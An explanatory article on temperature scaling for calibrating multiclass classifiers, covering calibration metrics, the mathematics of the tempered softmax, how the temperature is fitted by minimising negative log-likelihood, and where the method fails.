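# Temperature scaling for multiclass classifiers: how one temperature is fitted, why it works, and when it fails

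## Calibration and how it is measured

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained classifier attaches to its predictions. A classifier sorts inputs such as photographs or documents into a fixed set of classes, and most modern classifiers output a probability for every class. Those probabilities are often systematically wrong. For example, a model may give 95% to predictions that are right only 80% of the time. Temperature scaling divides the scores from which the probabilities are computed by one positive constant, the temperature, which the user chooses on labelled data kept out of training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to correct the overconfidence they had found in deep image classifiers, and it is now the usual first choice when there are more than two classes. How well it works depends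 partly on how calibration is measured, and the common measures can disagree.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These are the logits. They can be negative, and they have no fixed sum, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

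$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model with the classes cat, dog and toad gives a photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them. Cat is $e^{3-1} \approx 7.4$ times as probable as dog because their logits differ by 2.

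The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which also has the largest logit. Its probability is the confidence of the prediction. For the photograph, the predicted class is cat, with confidence 0.844.

### What it means to be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are correct it is underconfident. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the true class, the condition is

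$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction made with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether 0.8 was the correct confidence.

This is top-class calibration, since it involves only the probability of the predicted class. Full calibration requires that, among all inputs that receive the same probability vector $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, a fraction $q_k$ belong to class $k$, for every class. Suppose ten photographs all receive 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad. If they show seven cats, two dogs and one toad, the forecast is fully calibrated. If they show seven cats and three toads, it is still top-class calibrated but not fully calibrated, because the probability for dog is too high and the probability for toad is too low.

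The difference between the two notions matters when a decision depends on the second most likely class. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a self-driving car whose classifier must tell whether an image contains a person, an animal or no creature. Two outputs may give "no creature" the same top probability but divide the remainder differently between person and animal, and the car should perhaps not treat them alike.

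### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and the definition can't be checked at each confidence level on real data. Instead, predictions are usually sorted into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49%, for example, a little more often than the forecasts implied.

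The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and many later papers follow them. Pavlovic works through a toy case of nine predictions in five equal-width bins, two of which are empty:

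| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting each gap by the share of predictions in its bin gives an ECE of 0.104.

The ECE depends heavily on the bins. The same nine predictions give 0.049 with one bin and 0.176 with ten. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel only within a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example where they cancel completely. Half the predictions in a bin are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true frequency is 0.5 for both halves, so the measured error is zero even though every prediction is off by 0.15.

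Narrow bins don't solve the problem, because each holds few predictions and its accuracy is then largely chance. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations add up instead of averaging out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. Its true calibration error was zero, but its 15-bin ECE was still large across a million simulated datasets. They also compared three recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, on ten trained networks. The method with the lowest standard ECE was also the best by their closest estimate of the true error for only three networks. With a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and adapts the number of bins to the data, the two agreed for seven. These results give reason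 for caution about any claim that one method beats another by a few tenths of a point of ECE.

Equal-width bins have another drawback for modern networks, whose confidences are mostly close to 1. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that one or two bins then contribute most of the measured calibration error.

Another main criticism of the ECE is that it uses only the probability of the predicted class and ignores the other K−1. A physician, for example, may also care about the second or third most likely disease. The classwise ECE computes the binned error separately for each class and averages the results, but when there are hundreds of classes, nearly all the probabilities are tiny and can dominate the average. Binning whole probability vectors would address full calibration directly, but Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review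 of classifier probability calibration metrics* that most of the bins would be empty. Papers still usually report the ECE, which is best read as a rough measure of top-class calibration whose value depends on the bins and the sample size.

### Proper scoring rules

Two older measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy or log loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

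$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of input $i$. Most neural networks train on this loss. If the photograph above shows a cat, it contributes $-\log 0.844 = 0.17$, and if it shows a toad, it contributes 3.17. A probability of zero for the true class makes the NLL infinite. Lane warns that a single data point can therefore dominate the average, which is a problem when some of the labels are wrong.

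The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability vector and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. It runs from 0 to 2, so no single input can wreck it. The photograph contributes 0.04 if it shows a cat and 1.64 if it shows a toad. Some authors divide by 2 or by K, and scores from different papers are then not on the same scale.

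Both are proper scoring rules. Suppose the true class probabilities for some input are $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$. A loss is proper if reporting $p = q$ minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if $q$ is the only minimiser. The NLL is proper even though on each input it depends only on the probability given to the true class. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with a population whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. When the first class occurs, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss. But the second class occurs a fifth of the time, and the second forecast gives it a lower probability, so the expected NLL is 0.50 for the true probabilities and 0.64 for the other forecast.

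A proper score measures more than calibration. For a classifier $f$, let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same output $f(X)$. The expected score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration error is the average divergence $d$ between the model's forecast $f(X)$ and the class frequencies $C$. The refinement error is the expected loss $e$ that would remain if the model forecast $C$ instead, and it reflects how well the outputs separate the classes. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance and $e(C)$ is $\sum_k C_k(1-C_k)$. For the NLL, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k C_k \log (C_k/f_k(X))$, and $e(C)$ is the entropy, $-\sum_k C_k \log C_k$.

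Silva Filho and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration error and refinement error for an example with ten inputs and three classes. The model predicts (0.9, 0.1, 0) for four inputs, three from class 1 and one from class 2. It predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the other six, one from class 1, three from class 2 and two from class 3. The Brier score is 0.71, with 0.195 from calibration error and 0.517 from refinement error. Replacing each prediction with the class frequencies in its group, (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.17, 0.50, 0.33), would remove all of the calibration error. The refinement error would remain because the model gives the same output to inputs from different classes.

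A forecast that gives every input the overall class frequencies, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), is fully calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it cannot distinguish one input from another. Its Brier score is 0.64, all of it refinement error. That is better than the original model's 0.71 but worse than the 0.517 that model could achieve after recalibration. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast, and a model with a middling proper score may be a good one that needs a simple correction.

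On real data the split is hard to compute because nearly every input has its own probability vector, so there are no groups in which to count frequencies. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement error equals the lowest expected loss that any function of the model's outputs can achieve. One can therefore fit a correction to the outputs and use the remaining loss as an estimate of the refinement error and the reduction in loss as an estimate of the calibration error. If the family of corrections is too narrow, some calibration error remains and is counted as refinement error.

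### Post-hoc calibration and the calibration set

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained classifier frozen and learns a function that maps its outputs to better probabilities. Because the function receives only those outputs, it cannot distinguish inputs to which the classifier gave the same vector. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc methods, that the function can therefore raise the refinement error but cannot lower it, so any improvement in a proper score must come from better calibration.

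The correction needs labelled data on which the classifier did not train, known as the calibration set. Training data are unsuitable for this because the network has already fitted their labels. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training continues to raise its confidence because doing so further reduces the training NLL. Suppose a network ends training with 99% mean confidence and 100% accuracy on the training images, but 75% accuracy on new ones. It is slightly underconfident on the training images, so a correction fitted to them would raise its confidence further, even though its confidence on new images should be much lower.

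For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, held out 5,000 for calibration and tested on another 10,000. They assumed that all three sets came from the same distribution. The held-out set can be the one used to tune the training settings, so calibration need not require extra data. Because this set tends to be small, a search over all possible functions would overfit it. Practical methods therefore search only narrow families of functions. Temperature scaling uses one of the narrowest, with a single number to learn.

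## What dividing the logits by a temperature changes

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ turns the softmax probabilities into

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature is the same for all classes and all inputs. Some formulas are simpler in terms of the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$, which multiplies the logits. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. For the photograph of the cat, $T = 2$ turns the logits 3, 1 and 0 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629, and the probabilities of dog and toad rise to 0.231 and 0.140. Cat is still the most probable class, but it is now 2.7 times as probable as dog, which is the square root of the earlier ratio of 7.4.

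### The same operation on probabilities

That square root is an instance of a general rule. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $\beta$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{\beta}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. This works because the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and the softmax ignores such constants. Someone who sees only a commercial classifier's probabilities can therefore still apply the method, provided that the supplier hasn't rounded small probabilities to zero. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so temperature scaling can't restore those probabilities.

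Take the probabilities (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) at $T = 2$. Their square roots are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.949, which sum to 1.349, and dividing by that sum gives about (0.07, 0.22, 0.70). Other temperatures give the following:

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.703 | 0.77 |
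| 5 | 0.200 | 0.310 | 0.491 | 1.03 |
| very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |

As $T$ approaches 0, the top class takes all the probability (if several classes tie for the top, they share it equally). At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. As $T$ approaches infinity, every class's probability approaches $1/K$. Any positive temperature preserves the full ranking of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) notes that a user can therefore add such a correction to a deployed model without measuring its accuracy again. For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong prediction.

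### Entropy and the closest distribution

The last column of the table is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally probable. In the table it rises with the temperature, and this holds for any input. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that also shows how fast it rises:

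$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}(z_y)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the tempered distribution, and $\mathrm{Var}(z_y)$ is the variance of the logit of a class $y$ drawn at random from that distribution. The proof starts from $H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z_y]$, where $Z$ is the denominator of the softmax. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is the mean logit $\mathbb{E}[z_y]$, and the derivative of the mean logit is $\mathrm{Var}(z_y)$. When $H$ is differentiated, the two mean-logit terms therefore cancel, leaving $-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z_y)$.

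A variance can't be negative, so entropy never falls as the temperature rises. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, show that it strictly increases unless all the logits are equal, in which case the probabilities are uniform at every temperature. For the photograph of the cat, the variance at $\beta = 1$ is 0.71. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.9 should therefore add about 0.07 to the entropy, and it actually rises from 0.524 to 0.598. The temperature affects the entropy most when the distribution gives substantial probability to classes with very different logits.

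The result doesn't depend on using entropy to measure spread. As $T$ rises, the combined probability of the $k$ most probable classes never increases, for any $k$. Mathematicians call this relation majorisation, and Mattei and Loureiro trace the result to 1965 work on matrices. The confidence is the case $k = 1$, so it never increases as $T$ rises.

Lowering the temperature slightly raises a class's probability if its logit is above the mean logit, weighted by the current probabilities, and lowers it if its logit is below. The top class therefore always gains and the last class always loses, as *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) proves directly, while a class in the middle can do either. For example, if the probabilities at $T = 1$ are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the second class has a probability of about 0.26 at $T = 0.1$ and close to a third at very high temperatures.

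Of all distributions $q$ with a given entropy, the one closest to the model's distribution $p$ is always a tempered version of $p$, where closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_k q_k \log (q_k/p_k)$. Mattei and Loureiro state this theorem, which goes back at least to 1978, and illustrate it with the distribution (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and a target entropy of 0.9. Reaching that entropy takes an inverse temperature of about 0.37, or $T \approx 2.7$, and gives a tempered distribution of about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62).

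Another way to soften the original probabilities is to mix them with a uniform distribution. A mixture with 46% weight on the uniform part has the same entropy as the tempered distribution, with probabilities of about (0.16, 0.20, 0.64). Its divergence from the original is 0.38, compared with 0.34 for tempering. The difference lies mainly in the two unlikely classes. Mixing makes them nearly equal, while tempering keeps more of the model's evidence favoring the second over the first.

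The theorem requires a single most probable class and no zero probabilities. If two classes tie for most probable, their probabilities each approach one half as the temperature approaches zero, so tempering can't bring the entropy below $\log 2$. A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the target entropy as given, and finding the entropy at which the probabilities are calibrated requires labelled data.

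Guo and colleagues derive a related result for a whole calibration set. They maximize the total entropy of the probabilities while requiring only that the average logit of the true classes equal the average logit expected under those probabilities. The solution is a softmax with one temperature for all inputs.

### The only linear correction that keeps every prediction

Letting each new logit be a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant makes the method more flexible. The probabilities become $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a vector. Temperature scaling is the case where $W = \beta I$ and $b = 0$. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is also the only case that never changes the predicted class, apart from other matrices that yield the same probabilities.

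Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because it divides every logit by the same positive number. Any correction that treats classes differently changes the prediction for some input close enough to the boundary between two classes. For example, adding 0.3 to the logit of the first class, because the model tends to underrate that class, changes logits of 1, 1.2 and 0 to 1.3, 1.2 and 0. The prediction then moves from the second class to the first. Multiplying only the first logit by 1.2 does the same to an input with logits 2, 2.1 and 0.

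The proof makes this precise by testing the correction on a few simple logit vectors. It assumes that classes tied for the top remain tied, and for three or more classes it has four steps:

1. When all logits are zero, all classes tie. The new logits are then just the entries of $b$, so these must all be equal, and the softmax ignores them.
2. Let classes $i$, $j$ and $k$ have logit 1 and the rest 0. Classes $i$ and $k$ must still tie after the correction. They must also tie if the logit of $j$ is 0 instead. Subtracting one condition from the other shows that the logit of $j$ adds the same amount to the new logits of $i$ and $k$. Each logit therefore contributes equally to all the classes other than its own.
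3. When all logits are 1, all classes tie again. This forces the extra weight that each class gives to its own logit to be the same number, $\beta$, for every class.
4. When a single logit is 1 and the rest are 0, that class must still win, so $\beta$ is positive.

The new logit of class $k$ is then $\beta z_k$ plus a term that is the same for all classes. That term cancels in the softmax, which leaves $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta z)$. The same result holds for two classes, although that case needs a separate argument, and for corrections that are linear in the log-probabilities instead of the logits. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, reach the same conclusion geometrically. They divide the space of logits into regions, one for each winning class, and work out which matrices map every region into itself.

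A method that is more flexible than temperature scaling but never changes a prediction must be nonlinear. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. One lets the temperature depend on the input, and the other applies the same increasing function to every logit. Temperature scaling is the case where that function is linear.

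The theorem concerns a guarantee for all possible logits, so a matrix fitted to real data may still leave every prediction in a given test set unchanged. If it does change predictions, some of the changes may correct errors. The theorem also doesn't imply that a single temperature calibrates well. Mattei and Loureiro regard the method's good performance as an open question, since the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

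### What can change between inputs

The guarantees so far apply to one input at a time. Comparisons between inputs are less secure, and with three or more classes a change of temperature can reverse which of two predictions is the more confident. Consider input A with logits (2, 0, −10) and input B with logits (2, −0.8, −0.8):

| | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.881 | 0.730 |
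| Input B | 0.892 | 0.670 |

The model is more confident about B at first, and more confident about A after scaling. The confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and each of the others:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}$$

Input A has one competing class with a logit 2 below the top, and a third class so far below that it barely affects the confidence. Input B has two competing classes, each 2.8 below the top. At a low temperature the closest competitor matters most, so A has the lower confidence. As the temperature rises, more distant classes gain weight, and above about $T = 1.15$ B's two competitors together outweigh A's one, so B has the lower confidence. This is a realistic temperature, since Dabah and Tirer fitted values between 1.02 and 1.80 for six image classifiers.

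*Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) describes the same effect in terms of probabilities. Two predictions with equal confidence can have different confidences after scaling, depending on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. With two classes, the sum over the other classes has only one term, so the input with the larger gap between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature.

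The order of predictions by confidence matters when a system treats its more confident predictions differently from the rest. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that save computation by stopping at an intermediate layer when its prediction is confident enough. In its four-class example, the order of three images from most to least confident is A, B, C at $T = 1$; B, A, C at $T = 0.3$; and A, C, B at $T = 3$. Image B has a probability of 0.4 for one class and 0.2 for each of the other three, so no single class is close to the top one, but several have some probability.

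Another such system is a selective classifier, which declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested whether temperature scaling helps it reject the right inputs. On CIFAR-100, with three networks of different sizes, scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the quality of the selection almost unchanged. They argue that two inputs swap places in the confidence ranking only if their logits are finely tuned. This seems too strong, because a swap happens whenever the pair's switching point lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. Still, their measurements suggest that the swaps that occur do little to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Temperature scaling is therefore unlikely to help much in choosing which predictions to reject.

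Temperature scaling has a larger effect on prediction sets. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Dabah and Tirer applied three versions of it before and after temperature scaling, including to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. One version includes every class whose probability exceeds a threshold shared by all inputs. Its average set hardly changed, going from 1.62 classes to 1.57. An adaptive version adds classes in order of probability until their running total reaches a threshold. Its average set grew from 5.31 classes to 9.14, but its coverage became more even across classes. For the worst-covered 5% of classes, the average deviation from 90% fell from 12.6 percentage points to 9.0. The 90% guarantee for all inputs together held in every case.

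*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), which also uses a shared threshold, reports smaller confidence sets after calibration. It attributes this to temperature scaling improving the order of probabilities across inputs.

Higher temperatures make each input's probabilities more even, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that the class probabilities averaged over many inputs may become less even. Suppose a two-class model favours the first class by 8 logits on half of its inputs and the second class by 2 logits on the other half. The average probability of the first class is 0.56 at $T = 1$ and 0.63 at $T = 2$, because the strong predictions for the first class barely weaken while the moderate ones for the second class weaken a lot. Anyone who uses a classifier to estimate how common each class is should check the averages again after scaling.

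### Where the method came from

The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, in suitable units. Treating each class $k$ as a state with energy $-z_k$ gives the tempered softmax. Raising $T$ spreads the probability over more states, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the state of lowest energy.

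According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox was probably the first to use the idea for calibration, in 1958. To test whether probabilities for a yes-or-no event were calibrated, he fitted a multiplier equivalent to $\beta$ and checked whether it differed from 1. If the multiplier was between 0 and 1, he concluded that the "probabilities vary too much", which researchers would now call overconfidence. Medical researchers still use variants of this test.

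In 1999 John Platt proposed a way to convert the scores of two-class classifiers into probabilities. Platt scaling passes the score $z$ through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$ and learns the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ from data. Setting $b$ to zero leaves only the slope, which is an inverse temperature.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean made the tempered softmax familiar in deep learning in 2015 through distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. A high temperature raises the large network's small probabilities, so the small network can learn, for example, that a particular cat looks more like a dog than like a toad.

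In 2017, Guo and colleagues took the name from this line of work and presented the method as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to many classes. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Cox's test shows that the idea was older, at least for two classes, but their paper made it a standard tool for neural networks.

### The temperature setting of a language model

Many people know temperature as a user setting in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, divides the logits by the temperature, applies the softmax and draws the next token at random according to the resulting probabilities. Calibration uses the same formula but fits the temperature to labelled data. Users of language models instead choose it by hand to make the text more or less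 varied. Because the token is drawn at random, the temperature also affects what the model writes, whereas a classifier that always predicts its top class gives the same answer at every temperature. Researchers also fit temperatures to labelled data to calibrate language models, but setting them by hand is much more common.

Raising the temperature increases the entropy of each token's distribution given the tokens before it, but it can lower the entropy of a whole text, because early tokens affect how uncertain later ones are. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is almost certain to be 0. At a very low temperature, the model usually starts with 1, which leaves the second token uncertain. Raising the temperature makes it start with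 0 more often, so the second token becomes more predictable on average. Between $T = 0.1$ and $T = 0.5$, the entropy of the pair falls from about 1.077 to 1.053. The drop is small and the model is artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

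## How the temperature is fitted by minimising negative log-likelihood

To calibrate a frozen classifier, the user runs it on a labelled calibration set and chooses the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the tempered probabilities. Guo and colleagues fitted their temperatures this way, and it is still the usual procedure.

The NLL is a suitable loss because it is a proper scoring rule. Mattei and Loureiro add that, as the calibration set grows, the fit converges to the temperature whose probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training with the same loss made the network overconfident, but a single temperature fitted to thousands of held-out examples can hardly overfit.

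### The objective and its derivatives

Let $z_{ij}$ be the logit of class $j$ for calibration input $i$, and $y_i$ the true class. In terms of the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ij}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr].$$

The derivative of the first term is the mean logit under the tempered probabilities $p_{ij}(\beta)$, a fact that the entropy proof also used. The slope is therefore

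$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}(\beta)\, z_{ij} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr].$$

This is the average expected logit minus the average true-class logit. To differentiate again, note that $p_{ij}$ changes at the rate $p_{ij}(z_{ij} - \bar z_i)$, where $\bar z_i$ is the mean logit of input $i$ under its tempered probabilities. Multiplying by $z_{ij}$ and summing over the classes gives a variance:

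$$\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}}{d\beta^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim p_i(\beta)}(z_{iy}).$$

A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$. It is strictly convex unless, for every input, all classes have the same logit. Any local minimum a solver finds is therefore a global minimum.

The loss is not convex in $T$. As $T$ increases past the minimum, the loss rises towards a finite limit, which a convex function cannot do. It still has only one minimum, at the same temperature as when the loss is written in terms of $1/T$, but a solver that assumes convexity may take poor steps.

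At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. The left-hand average is what the mean logit of the true class would be if the labels came from the tempered probabilities, and the right-hand average is what it actually is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}(\beta)\, z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i}$$

For an overconfident model, the left side is typically too large at $T = 1$, so the slope is positive and lowering $\beta$ reduces the loss.

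Guo and colleagues use the same equation as the constraint in their maximum-entropy derivation, where $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces it. Minimising NLL over temperatures therefore gives the same probabilities as maximising entropy under this constraint.

Multiplying the slope by $\beta$ gives the NLL minus the average entropy of the tempered probabilities. The slope is zero at the optimum, so the NLL and the average entropy are equal there. Guo and colleagues show this for a network trained on CIFAR-100. Before scaling, the NLL on held-out images rises late in training while the entropy of the predictions falls. After scaling, the two curves coincide throughout training, and the fitted temperature rises over time.

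### A worked example

Suppose every calibration input has the logits (4, 0, 0), the first class is correct for 80% of them, and the other two classes are correct for 10% each. At $T = 1$ the confidence is $e^4/(e^4+2) = 0.965$, well above the accuracy. The NLL is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.965 - 0.2 \ln 0.0177 \approx 0.84,$$

and nearly all of it comes from the 20% of inputs that the model gets wrong.

The average true-class logit is $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. The expected logit is 4 times the tempered confidence, so the two match when the confidence is 0.80. This requires

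$$\frac{e^{4\beta}}{e^{4\beta}+2} = 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad e^{4\beta} = 8 \quad\text{and}\quad T = \frac{4}{\ln 8} \approx 1.92.$$

The probabilities become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the NLL falls to 0.64, which is also their entropy. At $T = 1$, the NLL was 0.84 and the entropy was 0.18. The difference between them equals the slope of the NLL with respect to $\beta = 1/T$ at $\beta = 1$, which is $4 \times 0.965 - 3.2 = 0.66$.

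Now suppose that all the errors fall on the second class, so the true frequencies are (0.8, 0.2, 0). The average true-class logit is still 3.2, so the fit gives the same temperature and the same probabilities. These probabilities are top-class calibrated but not fully calibrated. No other temperature would fix this, because the second and third logits are equal and so always get equal probabilities.

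If all inputs are identical, matching the average logit is the same as matching confidence to accuracy. Real calibration sets contain inputs with different logits, and only the averages over the whole set have to agree. Confidence can therefore remain too high for some inputs and too low for others, and a lower NLL doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

### When the fit has no sensible answer

When the classifier gets an input wrong, the true class's logit is below the top logit by some margin $m$. The loss on that input is at least $\beta m$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ rises. The loss on a correctly classified input, by contrast, shrinks towards zero. One error in the calibration set is therefore enough to keep the fitted $\beta$ finite, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that the minimiser is then unique.

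That minimum can still lie at $\beta = 0$, which means an infinite temperature. This happens when the slope at $\beta = 0$ is not negative, that is, when the true class's logit is on average no higher than those of the other classes. In the example above, it would happen at an accuracy of one third or less. So a finite, positive temperature requires at least one error and logits that favour the true class on average, as those of any useful classifier do.

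If the classifier gets every calibration example right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ decreases, so the fit drives $T$ to 0. The corrected model would then give 100% confidence to all its predictions. Mattei and Loureiro offer two explanations. The model may have learned a deterministic relation, in which case full confidence is right, or the calibration set may be too small. The second explanation is more realistic. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes no errors on 100 random examples about 37% of the time, and on 500 examples less than 1% of the time.

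One remedy is to require $T \geq 1$, so that scaling can never make the model more confident than it was. The drawback is that the constraint also rules out a correction for models that really are underconfident. The other is smoothing. Berta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, fit the temperature as usual and then mix the result with a small uniform part:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{n}{n+1}\, p_k(T) + \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

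Suppose a ten-class model makes no errors on 100 calibration examples. Without smoothing, the fit would give probabilities of 1 and 0, and the first error on new data would make the NLL infinite. With smoothing, the top class gets 0.991 and each of the others about 0.001. With 5,000 calibration examples, the change is negligible. On a benchmark of tabular datasets, smoothing slightly improved NLL.

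### The ceiling at ln K

At $\beta = 0$ every class has probability $1/K$, so the NLL is $\ln K$ whatever the logits are. Fitting can return $\beta = 0$, so the fitted NLL on the calibration set cannot exceed $\ln K$, which is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. It also cannot exceed the NLL before scaling, because fitting can return $T = 1$. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold on new data.

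If the model in the example were right only 40% of the time, with errors still evenly split, its NLL before scaling would be 2.44, far worse than the $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ of a uniform guess. Fitting would give $T \approx 13.9$ and lower the NLL to 1.089, slightly better than the uniform guess. Accuracy would still be 40%, so a large drop in NLL can simply reflect how overconfident the model was before scaling.

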